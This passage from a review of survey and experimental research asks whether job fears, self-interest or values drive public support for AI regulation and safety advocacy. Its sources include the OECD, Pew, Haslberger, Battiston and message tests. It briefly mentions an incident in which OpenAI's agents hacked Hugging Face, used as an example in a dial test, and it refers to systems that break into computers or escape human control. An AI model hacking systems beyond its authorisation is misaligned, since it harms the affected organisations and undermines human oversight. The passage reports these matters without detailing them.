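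Lundgren and Tallberg then estimated how each characteristic related to that answer among people in the same country who were alike in all the other characteristics included in the analysis.

| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation, in points on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over, compared with 18–34 | +0.60 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 |
| High income, compared with low | +0.62 |
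| Sees AI as a high risk, compared with a low risk | +0.63 |
| Answered three factual questions about AI correctly, compared with fewer | +0.26 |
| Professionals and managers, compared with people outside the labor force | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Manual workers, compared with people outside the labor force | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Left, compared with center | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Right, compared with center | −0.04 (not significant) |

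High earners were more supportive than low earners, which is the opposite of what the job-loss version of the economic explanation predicts. The difference was about as large as that between people who saw AI as a high risk and those who saw it as a low risk. Professionals and manual workers gave almost identical answers. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about job displacement are widespread and not concentrated in particular occupations.

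That may be right, but the study could also have missed an effect of occupation. It sorted people into four broad groups, so a translator and a surgeon would both count as professionals. It also held perceived risk constant. If clerks want regulation because the threat to their jobs makes them see AI as risky, the model would attribute their support to perceived risk rather than to their occupation.

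The same adjustment may have exaggerated the effect of income. If low earners are more afraid of AI and want it regulated for that reason, comparing them only with high earners who are equally afraid understates their support. This could be why Quinnipiac, which made no such adjustment, found almost no difference between income groups in the US.

The education result is also less reliable than the sample size suggests. Only 3 percent of the British respondents, about 60 people, had low education, and the survey firm counted some respondents more than 16 times to compensate. Around four in ten respondents across the seven countries failed an attention check. The question asked them to agree or disagree with a statement, and careless answers to this type of question can distort comparisons by education.

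The finding on ideology is a problem for the cultural explanation too. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions, on income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibility for people. The question on income equality is close to the economic side of egalitarianism, yet people on the left were not significantly more supportive of regulation than people in the center. However, the analysis combined seven countries, and opposite effects in different countries could cancel out. For example, the same view might make an American suspicious of AI companies but lead a Chinese respondent to trust the state's plans for AI.

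### What people want regulation to achieve

The same respondents took part in a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, and it had three features:

- Its aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
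- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. For example, a respondent might choose between international safety rules written by technology firms and national innovation rules written by governments.

This method measures how much safety matters to people without asking them directly. Because a computer assigned the features at random, the safety and innovation proposals were on average alike in every other way, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason. People chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals they saw and 44 percent of the innovation proposals. These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs.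 In the other pairs, people must have chosen safety about 61 percent of the time.

They cared much less about the other two features. Proposals from governments did about 3 points better than proposals from technology firms, and international rules did about 3 points better than national ones.

The preference for safety was about 12 points for AI in the workplace, the same as for policing and slightly less than the 14 points for warfare. It should have been strongest in the workplace if fear for their jobs were the main reason people wanted safety. The workplace was also the only area in which people had no clear preference for government over technology firms.

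But Lundgren and Tallberg did find one sign of self-interest. People who expected AI in the workplace to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than those who expected to benefit. They had preregistered this prediction. The pattern was the same for policing and warfare, though, so it could come from general pessimism about AI.

### Why the well-off want regulation but put safety less far ahead

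Lundgren and Tallberg also compared what they called elites with non-elites. The 1,632 elite respondents had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. The 6,446 non-elite respondents had none of these. Elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker than that of non-elites, and their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

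This and the finding that richer and more educated people are more supportive of regulation can both be true, because the two questions were different. One was about whether AI requires regulation at all, and the other was about what regulation should achieve. A bank executive could strongly agree that AI requires regulation because clear rules would make it easier for her bank to use AI. A cleaner might agree only mildly but still choose protecting people as the goal of any rules. The executive would look more supportive than the cleaner on the first question and less concerned with safety on the second.

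Support for "regulation" among high earners may not help safety advocates much, because some of it may be support for rules that speed AI up. Elites still leaned toward safety, however. This fits a version of the economic explanation in which people who expect to profit from AI want the state involved but don't want it to hinder AI development.

Differences between countries could also explain part of the difference between elites and non-elites. High earners made up 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese sample, but only about 13 percent in each of Germany, the UK and the US, so the elite group probably contained a disproportionate number of Indian and Chinese respondents. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and the preference for government was strongest in China. Lundgren and Tallberg's account of the elite comparison does not mention an adjustment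 for country.

They had not registered either the elite comparison or the analysis of who supports regulation in advance. Both are exploratory, and they need repeating.

### Expected winners and losers

People may not know they have the interest that their exposure score implies, so another approach is to ask them what they expect. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked a representative sample of British workers about the risks and opportunities that AI would bring to their own jobs. Twenty-four percent expected to lose and 10 percent expected to win, so about two-thirds did not clearly expect either.

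Workers' expectations correlated with experts' scores for their occupations, which suggests that many people have some idea of their position. But education, gender, age and sector of employment also affected what they expected, and the scores could not explain the political differences between expected winners and losers.

Green and colleagues found that winners and losers gave redistribution similar support. Self-interest alone would lead losers to want more of it, since they will need it and winners will pay for it. The two groups did differ over immigration and over investment in education and training. Support for redistribution may be similar because some winners feel they ought to share their gains. Another possible reason is that views on redistribution are long-standing and depend on much more than AI, so a new worry about work does little to change them.

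*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses exposure scores to study Western Europe. It starts from the premise that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and so improve their pay and job prospects. If they expect these gains to outweigh their losses from automation, they should want less redistribution. The observational and experimental data supported this argument. People in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution and the left, and more supportive of the mainstream right. They were also less supportive of the populist right, which increasingly favors welfare spending.

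The result suggests that exposed workers follow their interests, but many of them believe AI is in their interest. We should therefore not expect a high exposure score to predict support for slowing AI down. It might even predict opposition, although redistribution is a different issue and someone can want both low taxes and strict safety rules.

More than twice as many British workers expected to lose from AI as expected to win, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's description of exposed workers as optimistic. Part of the explanation may be that workers who expect to lose are spread across many occupations, including ones with low exposure scores. For example, a shop assistant may fear AI because she has read about layoffs, while a highly exposed consultant may use it every day and enjoy it.

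### Compensation or restraint

Workers who fear for their jobs might want *compensation*, such as benefits or retraining for those who lose out, or *restraint*, meaning measures that make employers slower to replace people. Safety advocates ask for a kind of restraint, so it matters which of the two these workers prefer.

The best evidence comes from the 2024 Risks that Matter survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. More than 27,000 people in 27 countries rated how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35 percent thought it likely or very likely, and the share was similar at every level of education. Across countries, it ranged from around 20 percent in Estonia and Austria to more than 50 percent in Turkey and South Korea.

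The survey also asked about four responses to technological change in the labor market, including a robot tax that companies would pay when they replace workers with machines. The table gives estimated support among people who were alike in education, income, job security, sex and age.

| Policy | Support among people who fear losing work to AI | Support among people who do not | Higher earners, compared with lower earners |
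|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | About 60% | About 47% | No clear difference |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% | Less supportive |
| Higher unemployment benefits | About half | About half, slightly lower | Less supportive |
| Retraining | About 53% | Over 60% | More supportive |

Fear of losing work to AI affected support for the robot tax more than support for the other policies. People who felt threatened were hardly more supportive of unemployment benefits than others, and they were less supportive of retraining, perhaps because it takes years to help, which is too long for someone who expects to lose their job soon and is nearing retirement.

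Low earners were more supportive of the two policies that would give people money, as the economic explanation predicts, but no more supportive of the robot tax. Fear of AI predicted support for that tax, which would make automation more expensive, better than current income did. Safety advocates looking for allies with an economic motive may therefore do better among people who feel threatened by AI than among people who are poor.

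A robot tax could restrain automation, but governments could also spend the money on compensation. Support for the tax may come from values as well as self-interest. People who thought that many welfare recipients do not deserve their benefits were more supportive of a robot tax, but less supportive of basic income and unemployment benefits. They may believe that people ought to earn their living and that the state should therefore protect jobs. People who wanted the government to do more for economic security were more supportive of all four policies.

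The survey also compared one opinion with another, and someone who dislikes AI may both predict that it will take her job and want to tax it, even if her job is safe. The evidence for the economic explanation would be stronger if the people who wanted a robot tax also worked in jobs that AI was replacing. Green and colleagues' results suggest that fear of losing a job to AI is only a rough guide to whether someone works in such a job.

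### Workers' fears in 2026

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports a UK survey from April 2026 that included 1,215 workers. Of these, 69 percent were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but only 38 percent were worried that AI would replace their own job, and 16 percent were very worried. Many British workers are therefore concerned about AI's effect on the wider economy rather than on their own jobs, as young Americans also seem to be.

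Workers with a higher education were more likely than other workers to be worried about their own jobs (45 percent, compared with 34 percent). With 740 workers in one group and 457 in the other, the margin of error on that gap is about 6 points before adjusting for weighting, so the difference is probably real. But the more educated workers were also more likely to be excited about AI making their jobs easier or more interesting (41 percent, compared with 28 percent), and to think AI could already do at least some of their daily work as well as they could (49 percent, compared with 33 percent). They seem to expect AI to change their jobs but to be unsure whether the change will be good for them.

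Their fears have some basis. Among the 460 employers in the study whose organizations used AI, 22 percent said they had cut jobs or reduced hiring because of it.

The pattern differs in the US when the question is about benefits. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), conducted June 11–16, covered 1,533 people aged 18 to 75 in the US labor force, drawn from a probability panel. Semafor reports that 40 percent of those earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000. Education made a similar difference. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, one in five people with a high school education or less expected AI to improve their job.

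High earners also have more experience with AI. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that about half of workers earning $100,000 or more used AI tools at least a few times a month, and that use was concentrated among white-collar workers and those with degrees. High earners' optimism may come from finding AI useful, or from having jobs in which they can decide how to use it.

Groundwork Collaborative, the liberal group that paid for the survey, described the results as another class divide. That fairly describes who expects to benefit from AI, but low earners aren't necessarily the most afraid of losing their jobs. A roofer, for example, may expect no benefit because AI has nothing to do with roofing. Common Dreams gives figures for two racial groups, and only 12 percent of Black workers and 4 percent of white workers thought AI could eventually replace their job.

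Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) describes a poll of workers earning under $50,000, in which 48 percent saw potential in AI and 52 percent were "fearful or unclear" about how it could affect their jobs. The second answer combines people who are afraid with people who are unsure. Because the poll covered only low earners, it also cannot show whether they are more afraid than people who earn more.

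More people report worry when a survey asks about their whole household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, which Konduparty reported in The American Bazaar, 53 percent of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The worry was similar across age groups, sexes and levels of education. This may be the better question for testing self-interest, because a retired man whose daughter is a paralegal has a stake in what happens to paralegals. But more than half of Americans share this worry, so it cannot explain much about why they disagree over AI safety advocacy.

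Many workers resent how they expect companies to divide the gains from AI. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found that 51 percent of workers thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6 percent said it would benefit workers. In the King's College London survey, 64 percent of British workers thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 8 percent expected society to share them fairly. Like the belief that the economy is rigged, this view is consistent with either explanation.

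### Job fears and the demands of safety advocates

Economic position explains support for some policies better than for others. Workers who feel threatened by AI are more likely than others to want a tax on automation, and low earners are more likely than high earners to want cash support. Neither pattern holds for regulation in general, which high earners supported at least as strongly as low earners in both Lundgren and Tallberg's survey and Quinnipiac's.

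These studies measured support for redistribution, training, taxes and regulation in general, so they do not show whether people who fear for their jobs are more likely to want a pause, a treaty on superintelligence or mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models. A worker's support for a robot tax is weak evidence of support for those policies, because the tax would apply to ordinary office software, which most safety advocates would leave alone.

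Support in Britain depends on the exact demand. In the King's College London survey, 66 percent of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Fifty-three percent wanted the government to guarantee retraining, and the same share wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a tax to fund it. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. Her conclusion is compatible with the 66 percent figure, because people may accept slower development in exchange for regulation without wanting the slowdown for its own sake. That figure covers the whole public, so it doesn't show whether workers who feared for their jobs were any more willing to accept slower development.

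Some researchers have begun to study support for AI regulation directly. In *New Technology, New Employment Threat*, Grant, Green and Evans designed surveys in Britain and the US to compare two possible sources of demand for regulation, people's exposure to AI at work and their concern for the national economy, the labor market and democracy. Their conference abstract gives no results. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko argue that self-interest and concern for society as a whole probably both matter, and they examine this with a survey experiment.

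A pollster could easily test this directly by asking workers about their occupation, what they expect AI to do to their jobs, and, separately, whether they support a robot tax, safety standards and a pause. If threatened workers were more likely than other workers to favor the tax but no more likely to favor a pause, fear for their jobs would explain support for protecting work but not support for AI safety advocacy. If they were more likely to favor all three, the reason would be less clear, because they might want a pause to protect their jobs or might be more worried about AI in general.

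## Experiments that change what people hear about AI

The OECD survey linked fear of losing work to AI with support for a robot tax, but a general dislike of AI could produce both. An experiment can separate these possibilities. Researchers pick half of a sample at random, give that half some information about AI and jobs, and then ask everyone the same questions about policy. Because chance decided who received the information, the two halves should be alike on average in income, values, party and distrust of technology. The effect is then a subtraction:

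effect = average answer of people who received the information − average answer of people who did not

The experiments below mostly randomize what people hear about AI, or do with it, before they answer questions, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* randomized the features of regulatory proposals. With 500 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 percentage points for a yes-or-no question, so small experiments can easily miss small effects.

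An experiment can show that a reason changes people's views without showing where their existing views came from. A report on layoffs might raise support for regulation among people who first became wary of AI because of a film. A small effect also doesn't show that layoffs had no influence on existing views. If most people have already read about layoffs, one more report may change little, even if the earlier ones formed their opinion.

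### News about jobs

Heinrich and Witko tested self-interest directly. They gave some participants news about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work and others news about its effects on white-collar, cognitive work, while a placebo group received neither. They expected either kind of news to raise overall support for regulating AI, which would suggest concern for society, and to raise it most among people whose own type of work was in the news, which would suggest self-interest.

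On average, people responded only modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. This fits Chong, Citrin and Conley's argument that people follow their interests when their stake is clear. A claims adjuster who knows what language models can do may realize sooner that a story about office work applies to her. But nobody assigned knowledge of technology at random, and people who have more of it probably also differ in education, income and attention to the news.

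Other experiments on technology and work have had mixed effects on policy preferences. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes two from 2022. Baobao Zhang told people about the risks of automation, either in general or for their own jobs, which changed their beliefs about those risks but not their policy preferences. Aina Gallego and colleagues gave people in Spain information about technological risks, which raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

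In an unpublished 2025 experiment, Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Gallego's and Anelli's results are more relevant to safety advocates, because attitudes to restraint changed but attitudes to welfare did not. The OECD survey showed a similar pattern. People may also find it harder to dismiss a machine doing their own work than a statistic, which could explain why Zhang found no effect on policy, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

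Information can also reduce people's worries. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects on the labor market reduced these concerns, although people's reactions depended on their prior beliefs. Support for restraint that rests on fear of mass unemployment could therefore weaken if the unemployment doesn't come.

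### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger and colleagues let people see for themselves what AI could do. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved a rude and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The best tenth of each group received a bonus, to encourage effort.

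Haslberger and colleagues found that using AI did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more negative about the technology, though they had predicted both.

| Answer | People told not to use ChatGPT | Difference among people encouraged to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is likely to replace me in my job within five years | 19% | −2.7 points (not significant) |
| I am likely to lose my job because others have better technological skills | 9% | +0.2 points (not significant) |
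| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 points |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 points |
| Political position, from 0 (left) to 10 (right) | 4.56 | −0.33 |
| The government should ensure training for all who want it (5-point scale) | 4.13 | +0.21 |
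| The government should ensure a job for all who want one (5-point scale) | 3.82 | +0.14 (borderline) |
| The government should ensure a decent living for the unemployed (5-point scale) | 4.03 | +0.13 (borderline) |

In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT expected to gain from AI, yet they moved slightly to the left and wanted the government to do more for workers. If they were thinking only of themselves, they would be expected to want less help for people who lose out. The researchers conclude that using AI made participants think about others who might be less fortunate.

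This is a reasonable guess, but the survey had no question about whether participants worried about other people's jobs. Participants did write down what they thought mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labor market, and those who had used ChatGPT were slightly less likely to mention job losses. Another possible explanation is that the second task influenced participants, because those who asked ChatGPT to assess the texts on basic income also read its evaluation of arguments about welfare.

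The averages also obscure how participants without a university degree responded, because graduates made up nearly four-fifths of the sample. The roughly 210 non-graduates responded as self-interest predicts. About 6 percent of those who did not use ChatGPT feared losing their jobs to people with better technological skills, compared with 14 percent of those who did. Those who used it also supported a government job guarantee more strongly, by almost half a point on the five-point scale, and placed themselves 0.6 points further left. They were no more likely to fear that technology itself would replace them, and the result needs repeating because each group had only about 100 people. Still, people with less education may have seen ChatGPT as a personal threat, while graduates saw it as a useful tool.

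Half an hour with a chatbot reduced both fear for humanity and support for government limits, so safety advocates could lose support as more people find AI useful. However, participants used a chatbot from mid-2023, and their tasks gave them no reason to think about systems that break into computers or escape human control. Matthias Haslberger and his co-authors also expect their result on jobs to change. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses.

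### Three political statements and three petitions

Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why AI had not divided voters as immigration and trade had. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they ran an experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy to test what would happen if politicians began to talk about AI.

Participants read one of three fictitious statements by a politician, or none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, chose policies from a list, and could pick one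 of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

| Answer | No statement | Effect of optimistic statement | Effect of balanced statement | Effect of pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Willing to sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 points | −1.4 points (not significant) | +0.9 points (not significant) |

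The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. The 2.7-point increase in Germany was not statistically significant. Intervention could include subsidizing AI, but people's reasons suggest that most of the added demand was for protection. Those who read the pessimistic statement were 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer.

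Near the end of the survey, participants estimated their chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years, and the estimates did not differ significantly between the groups. The statement therefore made people want politicians to act on job losses without making them more afraid for their own jobs, which is good evidence of sociotropic concern.

The effects on specific policies are harder to interpret. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Participants could choose as many policies as they liked, so reading anything about AI may have made them choose more. The robot tax was an exception, because people were more likely to choose it after reading the pessimistic statement than after reading the optimistic one.

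The pessimistic statement, which is closest to safety advocates' message, did not reduce anyone's willingness to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is therefore too broad for these advocates. The balanced statement did reduce willingness to sign, but mainly for the petition in favor of AI. Advocates might reasonably conclude that it is easier to get people to agree with warnings about jobs than to get them to sign a petition.

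The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Optimistic statements swayed pessimists, while pessimistic and balanced ones made optimists more likely to mention job losses. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had not campaigned on AI, since a party gains little from an issue on which voters move toward the middle. But their survey ended the day before the 2024 US election. By 2026 the parties had divided over whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, so the lack of party conflict they set out to explain had partly ended.

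The survey also measured egalitarianism and individualism with questions based on Kahan's work, which made it possible to test whether egalitarians react more strongly than others to news about jobs. Battiston and colleagues name four traits that increased polarization in response to the statements: being over 65, being neither in work nor in education, disliking technology and having a job highly exposed to AI. They do not list cultural values, and neither political ideology nor ignorance of how AI works made a significant difference. The result for ignorance seems to conflict with the strong responses that Heinrich and Witko found among people who knew about technology, but the two studies may have measured different kinds of knowledge. Only 24 percent of Battiston's control group knew that language models work by prediction, and many people who use such models every day might not know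 it either.

Almost 43 percent of all participants said they were willing to sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one after following a link at the end of the survey. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, 36 percent chose the pessimistic one and 12 percent chose the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to participants, so they don't know whether any statement changed how many people signed.

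The effects on policy views did not last either. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, and by then the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. The US election and the fall of the German government had happened between the two surveys. One statement on a screen is little exposure compared with two months of news, so a campaign that repeats its message might have a more lasting effect.

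### Jobs, children and extinction

The political statements were all about the economy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025, to learn which dangers campaigners should talk about. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

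They used *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the messages, chosen at random. The person picked the strongest and the weakest of the four as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Every message appeared about 3,500 times in all. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times chosen as strongest − times chosen as weakest) / times shown

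Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores only compare the messages with each other. Each question adds one "strongest" and one "weakest", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero. Some would score above zero and others below it whether all 18 messages persuaded people to act or none did. The test also had no control group that saw no message. It therefore shows that people preferred messages about jobs to messages about extinction, but not that either kind made them more likely to act.

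Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, a single line about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average. Without it, the average was zero, in the middle of the scale.

The breakdown by age suggests that the success of messages about jobs doesn't support the economic explanation. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and few of them can have been worried about their own careers. They may have been thinking of their children's prospects, which would still count as self-interest if it is defined by household. Messages about children also ranked second among people without children. The cultural explanation fares no better, because messages about inequality did poorly, and egalitarians should be easiest to reach on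 that theme. Those messages did best among people aged 25 to 34. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, much as Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll especially favored national-security testing.

In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message can therefore come first in a ranking exercise because it mentions something people worry about, and still give them no reason to join a campaign.

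Extinction messages did better in other research. When the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, "replacement" and "extinction" rated highest. The two findings are compatible because people can consider extinction an excellent reason not to build something and still be more likely to call a senator after hearing a message about their daughter's job. The institute campaigns on extinction, and its question was about advanced AI in particular, which probably brings extreme dangers to mind.

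Campaigners against AI's present-day harms often object that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination, misinformation and other current problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained alert to present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings, the University of Zurich reports. According to Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, they also gave priority to those threats. This agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues that fears about present harms are stronger, but it removes one argument against talking about extinction.

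### Who delivers the warning

Conservatives and liberals may need to hear about catastrophe from different sources. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on tests in which people listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each line. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026.

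The first script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Risks that participants had earlier dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible to them, and many were horrified.

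Most of them had not heard of the incident before, which helps explain why polls barely moved after the hacking incidents of 2026. The experiment also suggests that concrete examples can make warnings about catastrophic risk persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues ranked abstract warnings, so their ranking would not show this effect.

The comparison between rounds is much weaker evidence than a randomized test because weeks had passed and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The published summary also gives no scores or number of participants, so readers can't judge how large the "sizable" effect was.

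Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted such specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or governments to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that China would not hold back if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

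These reactions fit the cultural explanation in one respect. Conservatives could support the same rules as liberals without sharing their general view of regulation, but they needed a different argument for them. Dial tests can't show whether values or party loyalty caused this difference, because the participants' ideology was linked to both.

None of these experiments varied the messenger's party, so they don't test Zaller's theory of elite cues. Battiston and colleagues used a fictitious politician and changed only what he promised. They also cite a 2024 study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues that compared threats rather than messengers. It found that political messages about protecting workers were less effective when the threat was automation or AI than when it was immigration or offshoring.

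A direct test would show all participants the same proposal for mandatory safety standards and randomly attribute it to Trump, a leading Democrat or nobody. If partisan cues explain the party gap, attributing the proposal to Trump should make Republicans more favorable and Democrats less favorable. If egalitarian values explain the gap, the name should matter little. Researchers would need to measure values before participants saw the name, because a partisan cue could change how people describe their values.

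### From agreement to action

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes of the message or task. Haslberger's participants answered everything in one sitting, which took a median of 28 minutes. Trippenbach and colleagues write about mobilization, but they measured which sentences people picked in an online survey. Survey answers can differ greatly from action. Fewer than one in ten of the people who said they would sign Battiston and colleagues' petition actually signed it.

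Organizations that test messages usually want one they can use. Trippenbach and co-authors, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, start from the view that the public needs to be mobilized. Engagious likewise describes its main result as a "compelling narrative" for safety guardrails. This doesn't make either result wrong, and both teams reported that some of their favored arguments failed. But an organization looking for the best message has less reason to include a control group that hears no message, and without one, it can't tell whether the best message has much effect.

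Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, has proposed a better test. Its application on the funding website Manifund describes experiments in the United States and Britain that would compare harms including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The experiments would measure both what people intend to do and whether they sign a petition or join a campaigning group.

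The proposed samples may be too small. The budget allows for about 1,600 participants and eight versions of the survey, or at most 200 people per version in each country. With groups of 200, the margin of error on a difference in opinion is about 10 points, while the largest effect of Battiston's statements on demand for intervention was under 7. Actions such as signing a petition are rarer than opinions, so measuring effects on them requires even larger samples. If 3 percent of people sign a petition without hearing a message and 6 percent sign after hearing one, researchers would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

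## Comparisons between countries

Researchers can't randomly assign people to countries, so to study how national wealth, culture or government affects views of AI, they have to compare surveys from different countries. The largest recent surveys suggest that people in richer countries trust AI less, but they provide much less evidence on whether richer people trust it less.

### Concern and trust in five countries

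*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's survey of 25 countries, not including China, in the first half of 2025. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by telephone or face to face, and used its own panel for Americans. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned.

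*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) did include China. A University of Melbourne team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online panels around the end of 2024. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for the study.

| | US | Britain | Germany | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% | 39% | 29% | – | 19% |
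| Pew: trust own country to regulate AI effectively | 44% | 57% | 70% | – | 89% |
| Melbourne/KPMG: willing to trust AI | 41% | 42% | 32% | 68% | 76% |
| Melbourne/KPMG: AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 35% | 37% | 37% | 69% | 55% |
| Melbourne/KPMG: current rules and safeguards are adequate | 29% | 33% | 33% | 69% | 73% |
| Melbourne/KPMG: average concern about AI's risks (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

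Less concern about AI does not always mean more trust in it. Germans were much less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned about AI, but also less willing to trust it. Over half of Germans told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited.

Trust in AI differs more between advanced and emerging economies than concern about its risks does. Gillespie and colleagues found that 39 percent of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 57 percent in emerging ones. Concern about its risks was almost equal, at 79 percent in advanced economies and 78 percent in emerging ones. People in emerging economies expected more benefits, and fewer of them said they felt worried (56 percent, compared with 64 percent). They seem to see similar risks but to think AI is worth those risks.

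Pew's figures also show little difference in concern about AI between middle-income and rich countries. The World Bank classes nine of the 25 countries as middle-income. In the median middle-income country, 31 percent of people were mainly concerned, compared with 36 percent in the median rich country. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16 percent in both groups. Concern varied far more within each group, from 16 percent in South Korea to 50 percent in the United States and Italy among rich countries, and from 19 percent in India to 48 percent in Brazil among middle-income ones.

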